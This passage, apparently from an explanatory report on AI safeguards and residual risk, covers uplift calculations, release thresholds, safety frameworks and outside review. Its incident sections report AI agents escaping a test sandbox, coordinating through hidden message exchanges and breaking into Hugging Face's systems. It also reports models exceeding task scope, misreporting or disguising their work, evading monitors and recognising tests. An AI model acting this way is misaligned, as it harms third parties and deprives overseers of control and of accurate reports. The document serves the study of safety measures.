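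Finally, most of the inputs are estimates that nobody can check against experience, because the harms are rare or have never happened. If the experts' damage estimate is three times too low, the protected assistant adds $240 million in damage a year instead of $80 million. But the safeguards still remove 80% of the uplift, because an error in the damage or the number of attempts changes the result for every version by the same proportion. This makes the model better at comparing two sets of safeguards than at showing that either is good enough.

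Clymer and colleagues describe the model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but they think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. They also warn that if developers make every assumption very pessimistic, the results may raise false alarms and burden companies for no reason.

### Residual risk when models improve

A simpler safeguard gives the same averages as the one in the table. Suppose an attacker succeeds 1% of the time without AI and 5% of the time with an unprotected model, and a safeguard denies the model to 80% of attackers but does nothing to stop the rest. The average chance of success is

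0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%

The safeguard has removed 80% of the uplift, since the model now adds 0.8 percentage points of risk instead of 4. Yet the risk is still 80% higher than it would be without AI, at 1.8% rather than 1%. A company could accurately advertise the first figure while its critics accurately cite the second. The safeguard's efficacy, meaning the share of all harm it prevents, is only 64% because some attackers would have succeeded without the model.

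In general, if b is the chance of success without AI, u is the uplift from the unprotected model and e is the share of that uplift the safeguard removes, then

chance of success with the safeguard = b + (1 − e) × u

Now suppose a new model gives attackers five times as much uplift, 20 points instead of 4.

| Model | Share of uplift removed | Chance of success | Increase over the no-AI level |
|---|---|---|---|
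| Old | 80% | 1.8% | 80% |
| New | 80% | 5.0% | 400% |
| New | 90% | 3.0% | 200% |
| New | 96% | 1.8% | 80% |

With the old safeguard, the new model is as dangerous as the old model was with no safeguard. A better safeguard that removes 90% of the uplift still leaves more risk than the old model posed with its safeguard. To keep the risk from rising, the developer would have to remove 96% of the uplift, cutting the share that gets through from 20% to 4%.

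OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was far better at cyberattacks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. The share of requests not refused therefore fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. If Astra's answers are more than about five times as useful to an attacker as Sol's, this improvement alone would not keep the risk from rising.

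Nobody has a reliable figure for how much more useful they are. Refusals are also only one of Astra's safeguards. OpenAI added others, including closer monitoring of high-risk accounts and restricted access to the most advanced cyber abilities. The refusal rate by itself therefore doesn't show whether Astra's release made the world safer or more dangerous than Sol's did.

### Attackers who switch to another model

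The calculation so far assumes that people who can't use the model have to manage without AI, but they may try another company's model. FAR.AI's cost estimates suggest that some leading models are far easier to break than others, so an attacker has good reason to try several. Clymer and colleagues don't model this switching.

Suppose a less protected model gives attackers a 4% chance of success, and everyone whom the first company turns away uses it instead. The average becomes

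0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 4% = 4.2%

The first company's safeguard still denies its model to 80% of attackers, but it now prevents only a fifth of the uplift. If half of the attackers it turns away switch and the other half carry on without AI, the average is 3.0%.

Under full switching, the first company could prevent little harm by improving its own safeguard. Even if it denied its model to every attacker, the average would fall only from 4.2% to 4.0%. If the second company adopted a safeguard that independently turned away 80% of the people who came to it, the average would fall to about 2.3%. The first company might therefore prevent more harm by helping its competitor, for example by sharing a classifier, than by improving its own safeguard.

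Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to deal with because no company controls the copies. If an open-weight model is nearly as capable as a protected one, safeguards on the protected one prevent little misuse by people who know how to run the alternative. Before such a model exists, the safeguards can prevent a good deal of misuse. In the example with ten attempts a year, reducing the average chance of success from 5% to 1.8% prevents about one successful attack every three years. If an equally capable open-weight model appears a year later, that protection lasts about a year.

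Clymer and colleagues mention measures that would still work after an attacker switches models. For instance, society can make critical infrastructure harder to attack, which lowers the chance of success with any model. It can also limit the damage from successful attacks. If better preparation halves the damage per attack, it halves the expected harm whichever model the attacker uses.

### Rules for deciding what is enough

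None of these calculations determines how much risk is acceptable. Developers and governments can use several rules to decide, and the rules can lead to different decisions about the same system.

The simplest rule is a fixed limit on residual risk. Suppose a developer allows its assistant to add at most $100 million of expected harm a year. The protected assistant in the first example passes, because it adds $80 million. The stronger model with the 90% safeguard adds $200 million and fails, even though its safeguard is better. A fixed limit is easy to state and doesn't loosen as models improve.

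Someone has to estimate the risk well enough to compare it with the limit, and an error of a factor of three could reverse the result. A limit for each company also doesn't cap the total. If ten companies each stay within the limit but add $80 million of expected harm, together they add $800 million.

A second approach is to compare the system with what other models already allow. In the example where everyone switches, attackers would have a 4% chance of success even if the first company released nothing. Its release raises this to 4.2%, so the company can say it adds only 0.2 percentage points. This is a sensible way to estimate the effect of one company's decision, since holding back a model prevents little harm if people can easily get an equivalent.

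Comparison with other models is a flawed rule for the whole industry, though, because it becomes easier to pass as everyone else's safeguards get worse. Several companies could each justify weak protection by pointing to the others, even though together they could reduce the risk a great deal.

A developer could also weigh costs against benefits. In the example of the stronger model, raising the safeguard's effectiveness from 90% to 96% would prevent another $120 million of expected harm a year. The improvement is worth making if it costs less than that, including the losses to honest users whose requests it blocks. The other rules tend to leave out those losses.

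A cost-benefit comparison can be misused if the developer considers too few options. Suppose a stronger model is worth $5 billion a year to its users and, without any safeguard, adds $2 billion of expected harm. Releasing it without a safeguard looks better than not releasing it, but releasing it with a 90% effective safeguard would probably be better still. The benefits and harms also fall on different people. The victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model, and they had no say in the decision to release it.

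A fixed limit on expected harm and a cost-benefit test both treat a small chance of an enormous disaster as equivalent to a larger chance of a smaller one when the expected harm is the same. For example, a system with a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of killing 10 million people has an expected toll of 100 deaths a year, the same as a product that reliably kills 100 people a year. Many people would regard the system as much worse, because a society can compensate for and learn from the smaller harm in ways it can't after a catastrophe.

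People who think this way may prefer a precautionary bar for catastrophic harm. The developer must then show that the chance of catastrophe is extremely low, whatever the benefits of release. This is hard to prove, since ruling out even a 1-in-100,000 miss rate would take about 300,000 independent attempts without a success. A strict enough bar amounts to a ban, and people who favour it have to accept that some models may never pass, including ones that would have been safe.

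### How companies and the EU apply these rules

Official policies mix these rules, and they usually leave the most important number to the company.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025 to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, requires each company that signs it to set a fixed limit on risk, but lets the company choose that limit. The company defines risk tiers, mostly by what a model can do, and decides which risks are acceptable, with a safety margin. If it judges a risk unacceptable, it must not go ahead.

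OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models that the AI Act covers. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that it defines systemic risk as foreseeable events that could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. The definition sets a threshold for severity, but not for how likely such an event can be before the company has to stop.

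OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. OpenAI says it won't release a model at the "High" level until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. At the "Critical" level, safeguards must also do this during development. An internal group of leaders recommends which safeguards are needed, senior management accepts or rejects its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

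OpenAI takes a precautionary approach to classifying models. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had not yet concluded that Astra had them, but it paused any work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

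OpenAI relied more on judgement to decide whether the protection was sufficient. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and said that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It gave test results, such as the 91.5% refusal rate, but no maximum acceptable risk to compare them with. Readers can see that Astra did better than Sol on these tests, but not how much worse it could have done and still passed.

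Company policies can also depend on what competitors do. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, which tests AI systems, lists a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before their safeguards are ready. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic dropped its version of this commitment in February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

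There is a reasonable argument for a company committing to pause only if it has a significant lead, since its pause may prevent little harm if a rival soon releases something equally dangerous. But if two companies are level, neither has a significant lead, so neither would pause. The condition removes the commitment in close races, where people worry most that companies will neglect safety.

The vagueness of these documents may matter more in future. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses 12 companies' policies with criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, notes that new laws increasingly treat such policies as a way to hold companies accountable. A regulator can check much more easily whether a company kept a promise to stay below a stated level of risk than whether it minimised risk "sufficiently".

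### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

In late September 2026, OpenAI decided that GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, was not safe enough to release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes exceeded the scope of its tasks without asking, and in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting its work to users.

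Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that the new model was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. Such persistence is useful except when the model meets a restriction it should respect, so OpenAI had to choose between persistence and confidence that the model would stop when it should.

The worry here was that the model would do something unauthorised for a person with an innocent request, so misuse safeguards would not have solved the problem. Clymer and colleagues' uplift model doesn't cover this case, because it estimates how much an assistant helps a person who wants to cause harm. OpenAI could have released the model and relied on monitors to catch unauthorised actions, but earlier that month it had written that monitoring "cannot replace good alignment" as models become more capable.

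In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit for holding the model back but argues that a private company shouldn't be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product. A company that can set the standard for release, test the model and announce the result can also lower the standard next time without outsiders noticing.

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that this was nearly two months after OpenAI scrapped the earlier update and days before its rival Anthropic was due to go public. Competitive pressure of this kind makes a published threshold valuable, though the timing doesn't show that competition influenced the decision.

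A day later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company now uses safety cases and requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. A less well-aligned model could in principle pass if containment and monitoring were strong enough, though OpenAI says that alignment becomes increasingly important as a model gains broader access.

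The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was better at evading monitors in some tests, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. The model had also become less resistant to jailbreaks during development, and OpenAI adjusted its refusals in response. The company said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet, expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and tightened access to versions with fewer restrictions.

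thezvi argues that similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. The residual-risk calculation gives another reason for concern. If a model becomes more capable but is just as likely to misbehave, the expected harm rises unless the other layers improve enough to compensate. OpenAI evidently believes they have.

GPT-6.2 Astra also had a milder form of one of the problems OpenAI cited for shelving GPT-6.1, or at least a similar one. It was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI must have judged that the fault was small enough to accept, or that the protections around the model were strong enough to make it acceptable.

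## Why are safeguards trusted more than they deserve?

A company that judges its safeguards good enough can be wrong about how well they work, or it can be right and then take more risk because it has them. Suppose a company believes that one agent in a million will escape its sandbox. If one in a hundred really escapes, the company has misjudged the sandbox. If the estimate is right but the company feels so safe that it runs a million agents, the problem is its change in behaviour. Better testing would expose the bad estimate but wouldn't stop the company from running the extra agents.

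### When the safety argument is wrong

Suppose a safety case puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is sound. The argument might contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

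where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is, then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

The risk is about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the figure in the safety case. The table applies the same 1% and 10% to other claims.

| Risk claimed | Risk after allowing for a flawed argument |
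|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 500 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 1,000 |

Allowing for the chance that the argument is flawed hardly changes the estimate of an ordinary risk, but it accounts for nearly all of a very small one. A company that spent a year refining its estimate from one in a million to one in a billion would have achieved almost nothing. It would do better to look for mistakes in the argument or make them less dangerous. If a further safeguard cut the chance of catastrophe under a flawed argument from 10% to 1%, the total risk would fall to about one in 10,000.

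There are no good figures for how often AI safety cases contain serious flaws, so estimates have to come from other fields. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. That is a lower bound, since a paper can be badly wrong without being retracted. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time, despite having strong reasons to be careful. The 1% in the example may therefore be too low.

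An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations, so Ord and colleagues break down the chance that it is sound:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

In a misuse safety case like the one Clymer and colleagues proposed, the theory might be that only novices gain much from the assistant. The model converts the red team's times into expected harm, and the calculations are the arithmetic in the spreadsheet. If a reviewer is 95% confident in the theory, 95% in the model and 99% in the arithmetic, there is about an 11% chance that at least one of them is wrong.

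Experts can make such mistakes even when they know the stakes are high. In 1954, American weapons designers predicted that a nuclear test called Castle Bravo would yield 4–8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout irradiated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

If an argument puts a risk at one in a million, doubt about the argument pushes the estimate up, because nearly every other value the risk could have is higher. For moderate risks, extra uncertainty could just as well lower the estimate as raise it.

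Another objection is that no argument is certain, so this reasoning might forbid everything. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000, and the risk in the example falls to about one in 90,000. But two arguments can share a mistake, just as layers of safeguards can share a cause of failure.

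Ord and colleagues consider the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed to be the hardest quantity in the formula to estimate. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, ran for five years on the basis of a safety report with a gap in its reasoning. The report treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been around to observe its destruction. When two researchers corrected for this, they concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original analysis had claimed.

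Physicists can be far too confident. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a talk in which Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. It is hard to believe that anyone's chance of being wrong is that small.

Expert testers at the AI Security Institute eventually broke the safeguards of every leading model they tried. Breaking a model's safeguards doesn't by itself cause a catastrophe, but it means that if a developer's argument for its safeguards is wrong, the developer can't assume they would hold for some other reason.

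### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The tests measured how well the agents could find and exploit software weaknesses. To see the agents' full ability, OpenAI ran them without several of the safeguards in its customers' versions and relied on the sandbox to contain them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had tested and validated the sandbox. OpenAI also expected the agents to work separately from one another.

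Both assumptions were wrong. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. Agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The sandbox failed because the agents found previously unknown weaknesses in a service connected to it. OpenAI's tests could only show that the sandbox withstood what the testers had tried. That kind of error is understandable, but OpenAI kept trusting the sandbox after it had evidence of a problem, which is harder to excuse. The table draws on OpenAI's August technical report.

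| Date in 2026 | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unapproved message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
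| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that an internal service had come under the agents' control | OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

By 19 July, the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days, and Hugging Face had already disclosed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI agrees that some of them should have led to an earlier response.

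OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it didn't run them on these tests. It now believes its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. Still, the purpose of the tests was no reason to leave the monitors off, because a monitor that only raises alerts doesn't stop a test from measuring what a model can do.

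Besides redesigning its layers of containment, OpenAI now requires these monitors for all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June the test kept running because nobody saw enough reason to stop it.

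### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Both Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment, believed that the models had no internet access, and the models were told so in their instructions. But a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so the models didn't need to break out of the test environment.

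Mistakes are easy to make when two organisations each handle part of a job. Ord and colleagues give the example of a spacecraft that NASA lost near Mars in 1999 because a contractor's software used imperial units where NASA's expected metric ones.

Anthropic found the three incidents in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. Before that, it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts. Someone who picked 1,000 of these runs at random and read them perfectly would have had only about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. Checking the connection from inside the test environment would have been much easier and would probably have revealed the error before any test began.

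The review also missed an incident, because Anthropic had relied on an automated search by AI agents that overlooked a set of transcripts. In August the company found this fourth incident among them, a January breach that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. According to a later assessment by Anthropic, the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

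US Representative Casar's office objected in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic deserves some credit for looking, since the two affected organisations it first reached hadn't noticed either.

Anthropic also put too much trust in what the models wrote about their situation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had repeatedly described their surroundings as a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had been biased towards believing they were in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against it. It now thinks it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements.

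One of Anthropic's new monitors later made much the same mistake. When the company tested it on the most serious incident, the monitor concluded from the model's reasoning that no real harm was taking place. Anthropic says other safeguards, including the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the behaviour. Anthropic's checks before release had not detected misalignment this severe.

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". It now wants testers to verify that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation and to monitor each run live. It also wants them to tell the model that it must not use the internet, rather than that it can't. If the sandbox turns out to be open, the prohibition still applies, but a model that was told it had no access may conclude that nothing it reaches is real.

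These cases show that well-funded, expert companies can be wrong about a basic fact for months. The cases became public because isolation failed, so they don't show how often it holds.

### Risk compensation

People may also respond to a safeguard by taking more risk, which economists and psychologists call risk compensation. The best-known claim of this kind comes from the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that the safety devices newly required by law in American cars had not reduced road deaths, because drivers who felt safer drove less carefully. Engineering studies had implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices. Peltzman also found some evidence that the devices had saved people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths.

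A simple formula shows how much extra risk would cancel a safeguard. If the safeguard removes a share e of the harm from each risky act, and people then increase their risk-taking by a share k,

harm with the safeguard ÷ harm without it = (1 − e) × (1 + k)

If a safeguard removes a fraction e of harm, its benefit disappears when people increase the risk they take by a fraction e ÷ (1 − e). For the cars Peltzman studied, e was about 17%, so drivers had to take only about 20% more risk to cancel the benefit. A safeguard that removes 90% of harm fails to help only if people take ten times as much risk as before. Complete compensation is therefore much more plausible for weak safeguards than for strong ones.

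Later studies support partial compensation better than they support Peltzman's full claim. In a study of Munich taxis, cabs with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as cabs without them, and observers noted riskier driving in the cabs that had them. But Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that American seat-belt laws had reduced deaths, and they found no significant evidence that drivers compensated. James Hedlund's 2000 review of the research suggests why the results differ. People are more likely to compensate when they notice a safeguard and can gain from taking more risk. Better brakes let a taxi driver go faster, while a seat belt doesn't.

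AI developers fit Hedlund's description quite well. They know which safeguards they have, and they can profit by releasing a more capable model or giving an agent more freedom. But there seem to be no studies of AI developers comparable to those of drivers. The closest evidence is the summer's incidents, in which both companies ran models with fewer safeguards because they trusted the isolation. This evidence is weak, because the companies left off some safeguards to get accurate measurements, and nobody knows what they would have done with a sandbox they trusted less.

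### The levee effect

Flood planners worry about a slower form of the same problem. A levee keeps out ordinary floods, so people build houses and factories behind it, and a flood that gets over the levee destroys far more. The geographer Gilbert White warned in the 1940s that flood defences could increase losses in this way.

Suppose a town floods once in 20 years and each flood does $10 million of damage, for an average of $500,000 a year. A levee reduces flooding to once in 100 years, which cuts the average to $100,000. If development behind the levee then raises the damage from one flood to $60 million, the average becomes $600,000, and the town is worse off than before it built the levee. If the damage rises only to $40 million, the average is still lower than before, at $400,000, but the town faces a rarer and larger disaster for which it might be less prepared.

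Researchers have documented growth behind levees in many places, but it is harder to show that the levees caused it, because governments tend to build them where they already expect growth. A town can also gain a great deal from using the protected land, so higher flood losses don't prove that the levee was a mistake.

For AI, the equivalent would be a company that connects its agents to more of its systems because a monitor has worked well so far. Anthropic says that by April its internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown its traditional methods for controlling access and monitoring activity. That resembles building on a flood plain, but agents had also become much more useful, which probably explains the growth by itself. Anthropic doesn't suggest that confidence in its safeguards was the cause.

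### Redundancy and neglect

Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* argues that guards may neglect their own layer of security because they count on the others. The argument applies to other safeguards too. The space shuttle Challenger had two rubber seals in each joint of its booster rockets. Managers kept approving flights after they found erosion in the first seal, partly because there was a second one behind it. In January 1986, cold weather impaired both seals, and the shuttle broke apart.

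Sagan's earlier work on nuclear weapons accidents makes the related point that backups can hide faults. Suppose ten people a month try to misuse a system that has one safeguard. If the safeguard stops working, all ten succeed, and the developer will probably soon notice. Now suppose there is also a second, independent safeguard that misses 1% of attempts. If the first one stops working, it takes ten months on average before anyone gets through. The system is much safer than it would be without the second safeguard, but the developer could believe for most of a year that both safeguards are working.

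In the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested, the classifiers hid how rarely the model itself refused certain dangerous requests.

A safeguard can also be missing from part of a company's work without the public knowing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the bioweapon classifiers Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not cover these contractor chats until April 2026. Outsiders learned this from the company's Risk Report that August.

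Most of the evidence that redundancy itself makes people careless comes from case studies. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation shows what would follow from certain assumptions about guards, but not whether real guards behave that way. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), a comment on Sagan's paper, claims that many attempts to improve safety and security, by experts as well as amateurs, have the opposite effect. This is an opinion, and "many" could still mean a small minority of attempts.

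### Automation bias

The evidence is strongest for automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a simulated flying task, with or without a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to flag a problem, people who had it were more likely to miss the problem than those who had only the instruments. Some also followed the computer's advice when the instruments contradicted it. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that experts are susceptible too, and that simple practice doesn't eliminate the bias.

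Researchers have found something similar among users of AI. In a 2023 study by Neil Perry and colleagues, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistant was primitive by current standards, and the study was about trust in an AI's work, which may differ from trust in the safeguards around it.

The developers' own incidents are mixed evidence for automation bias. Anthropic's first review relied on an automated search that proved incomplete. But when automated monitors flagged faults in Anthropic's training environments, human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed the warnings as false positives. Automation bias can't explain those dismissals, because the reviewers trusted the monitors too little.

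A simpler explanation for both mistakes is that people accept the answer that lets them get on with their work. Ord and colleagues describe a related bias in risk assessment, where people who want a particular result are more likely to reach it. When real problems are rare, most alerts are false, so a reviewer who dismisses them will usually be right and may become careless about the few that are real.

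### Outside testing

Outsiders have less reason to want a favourable result, and their reviews can add to a company's own assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

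Outsiders can find only the mistakes that their access and time allow. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They had over a thousand very long transcripts to analyze and had to leave much of that work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised what it did, though always on a small scale. Checking OpenAI's own report was outside the scope of their investigation.

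The company under review usually also controls what the public learns. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed another part of the same document. It removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers can see METR's main conclusions but have to take much of the evidence on trust.

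METR depends on companies for access. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. METR doesn't take payment for such work, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI for this investigation.

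The argument-error formula gives a rough estimate of how much such reviews help. If outsiders would find and correct half of all serious flaws, a review reduces the chance of a flawed argument from 1% to 0.5%, and the risk in the original example falls from about one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. That reduction is well worthwhile, but the risk is still far above the one in a million claimed in the safety case.

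Deeper investigations should catch more. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate the root causes of serious incidents, including whether particular training led to the behaviour, and to assess whether the planned fixes would work. METR accepts that a full investigation might take weeks or months. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for an initial eight weeks, giving it wide access to transcripts and allowing employees to share confidential information.

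### Caps on credit

A developer can also cap the credit it gives any one safeguard, regardless of test results. Suppose it never assumes a miss rate below 1%. A sandbox whose designers believe it fails once in a million attempts then counts as failing once in a hundred. If the developer's standard is one in 10,000, the sandbox alone isn't enough. Adding a monitor that also qualifies for a 1% miss rate would meet the standard if the two fail independently. Since they might fail together, the developer would also need to cap the credit for the whole stack.

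A 1% cap has nearly the same effect as assuming a 1% chance that the safeguard is worthless for some reason nobody has thought of. Nuclear engineers similarly limit the reliability they will claim for a single computer-based safety system. Such a rule would have helped in both of the summer's cases, where the developers relied almost entirely on isolation.

A cap gives an excellent safeguard no more credit than a good one, so a developer who could build one very strong barrier may spend the money on a weaker second one instead. The cap's level is also bound to be somewhat arbitrary. A cap therefore makes most sense for safeguards without a long record against the kind of attack they face, which currently includes almost all AI safeguards.

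### Scoring forecasts of failure

Developers could find out how overconfident they are by writing down forecasts and checking them later. Suppose a security team forecasts a 1% chance of failure before each of 20 sandbox tests, and three sandboxes fail. If the forecasts were right, three or more failures would occur in only about one in 1,000 sets of 20 tests.

Forecasters often use the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The team that said 1% scores 0.147, while a team that had said 15% each time would score 0.128. An organisation that kept such scores could learn whose estimates to believe.

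Nobody can check a one-in-a-million forecast this way, because nobody has millions of comparable cases. Ord and colleagues suggest looking at smaller, more common failures that the same theory predicts, and AI has plenty of these. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in the spring, it found problems in more than 10% of those it was using. Someone who had forecast 1% would have learned that their estimate was more than ten times too low. A team that predicts small faults well may still be bad at predicting disasters, but a team that is badly wrong about small faults shouldn't expect anyone to believe its forecasts of disasters.

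Risk forecasts have to be numbers. The Next Web notes that Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "very low" in February and "low" in August. Neither phrase has a number attached, so nobody can tell how much the estimate changed or whether the first one was too optimistic.

### The cost of too much distrust

Rejecting a useful safeguard because it is imperfect can also lead to deaths. In 1999 the manufacturer of RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea, withdrew it from the US market after researchers linked it to a bowel obstruction in roughly one in 10,000 vaccinated infants. In poor countries, where the virus was killing hundreds of thousands of children a year, the vaccine would almost certainly have prevented far more deaths than it caused. But those countries didn't adopt it, and replacements took several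 years to arrive.

Distrusting AI safeguards also has drawbacks. Developers who don't trust a classifier to tell harmless requests from harmful ones may set it to block both. Disease researchers ran into this problem when Claude's restrictions interfered with their work during an outbreak. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. The pause was sensible, but while it lasted the company learned less about what those models could do.

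The argument-error formula also applies to arguments that a safeguard is useless, since they may be flawed just like arguments that it is nearly perfect. Without a filter, the chatbot discussed earlier would contribute to 200 frauds a year. If its developer believes a filter would prevent 90% of them, but there is a 30% chance that the filter does nothing, the expected efficacy is 63%. The developer should then expect 74 frauds instead of 20, which may be a good reason to add other protection or to avoid giving the chatbot riskier work. But the filter would still prevent an expected 126 frauds, so the developer should use it unless blocking honest requests would do more harm than those frauds.

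## How should safeguards be planned if some of them will fail?

A developer who keeps an imperfect filter, because it prevents more harm than having none, still has to decide what happens when the filter misses something. Engineers in older industries make that kind of decision before they switch a plant on. Adapted to AI, their order of work is roughly this:

1. Map the paths by which the system could lead to harm.
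2. Give each path safeguards that prevent the harm, detect it, limit it and repair it.
3. Find what those safeguards share.
4. Estimate the residual risk.
5. Decide what will reveal that a safeguard has failed.
6. Fix in advance who restricts or withdraws the system, and when.

The order of planning matters because a risk estimate is of little use until someone has looked for shared causes of failure, and people can agree on a rule for withdrawing a system much more easily before there are customers and revenue to lose.

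### Mapping paths and assigning safeguards

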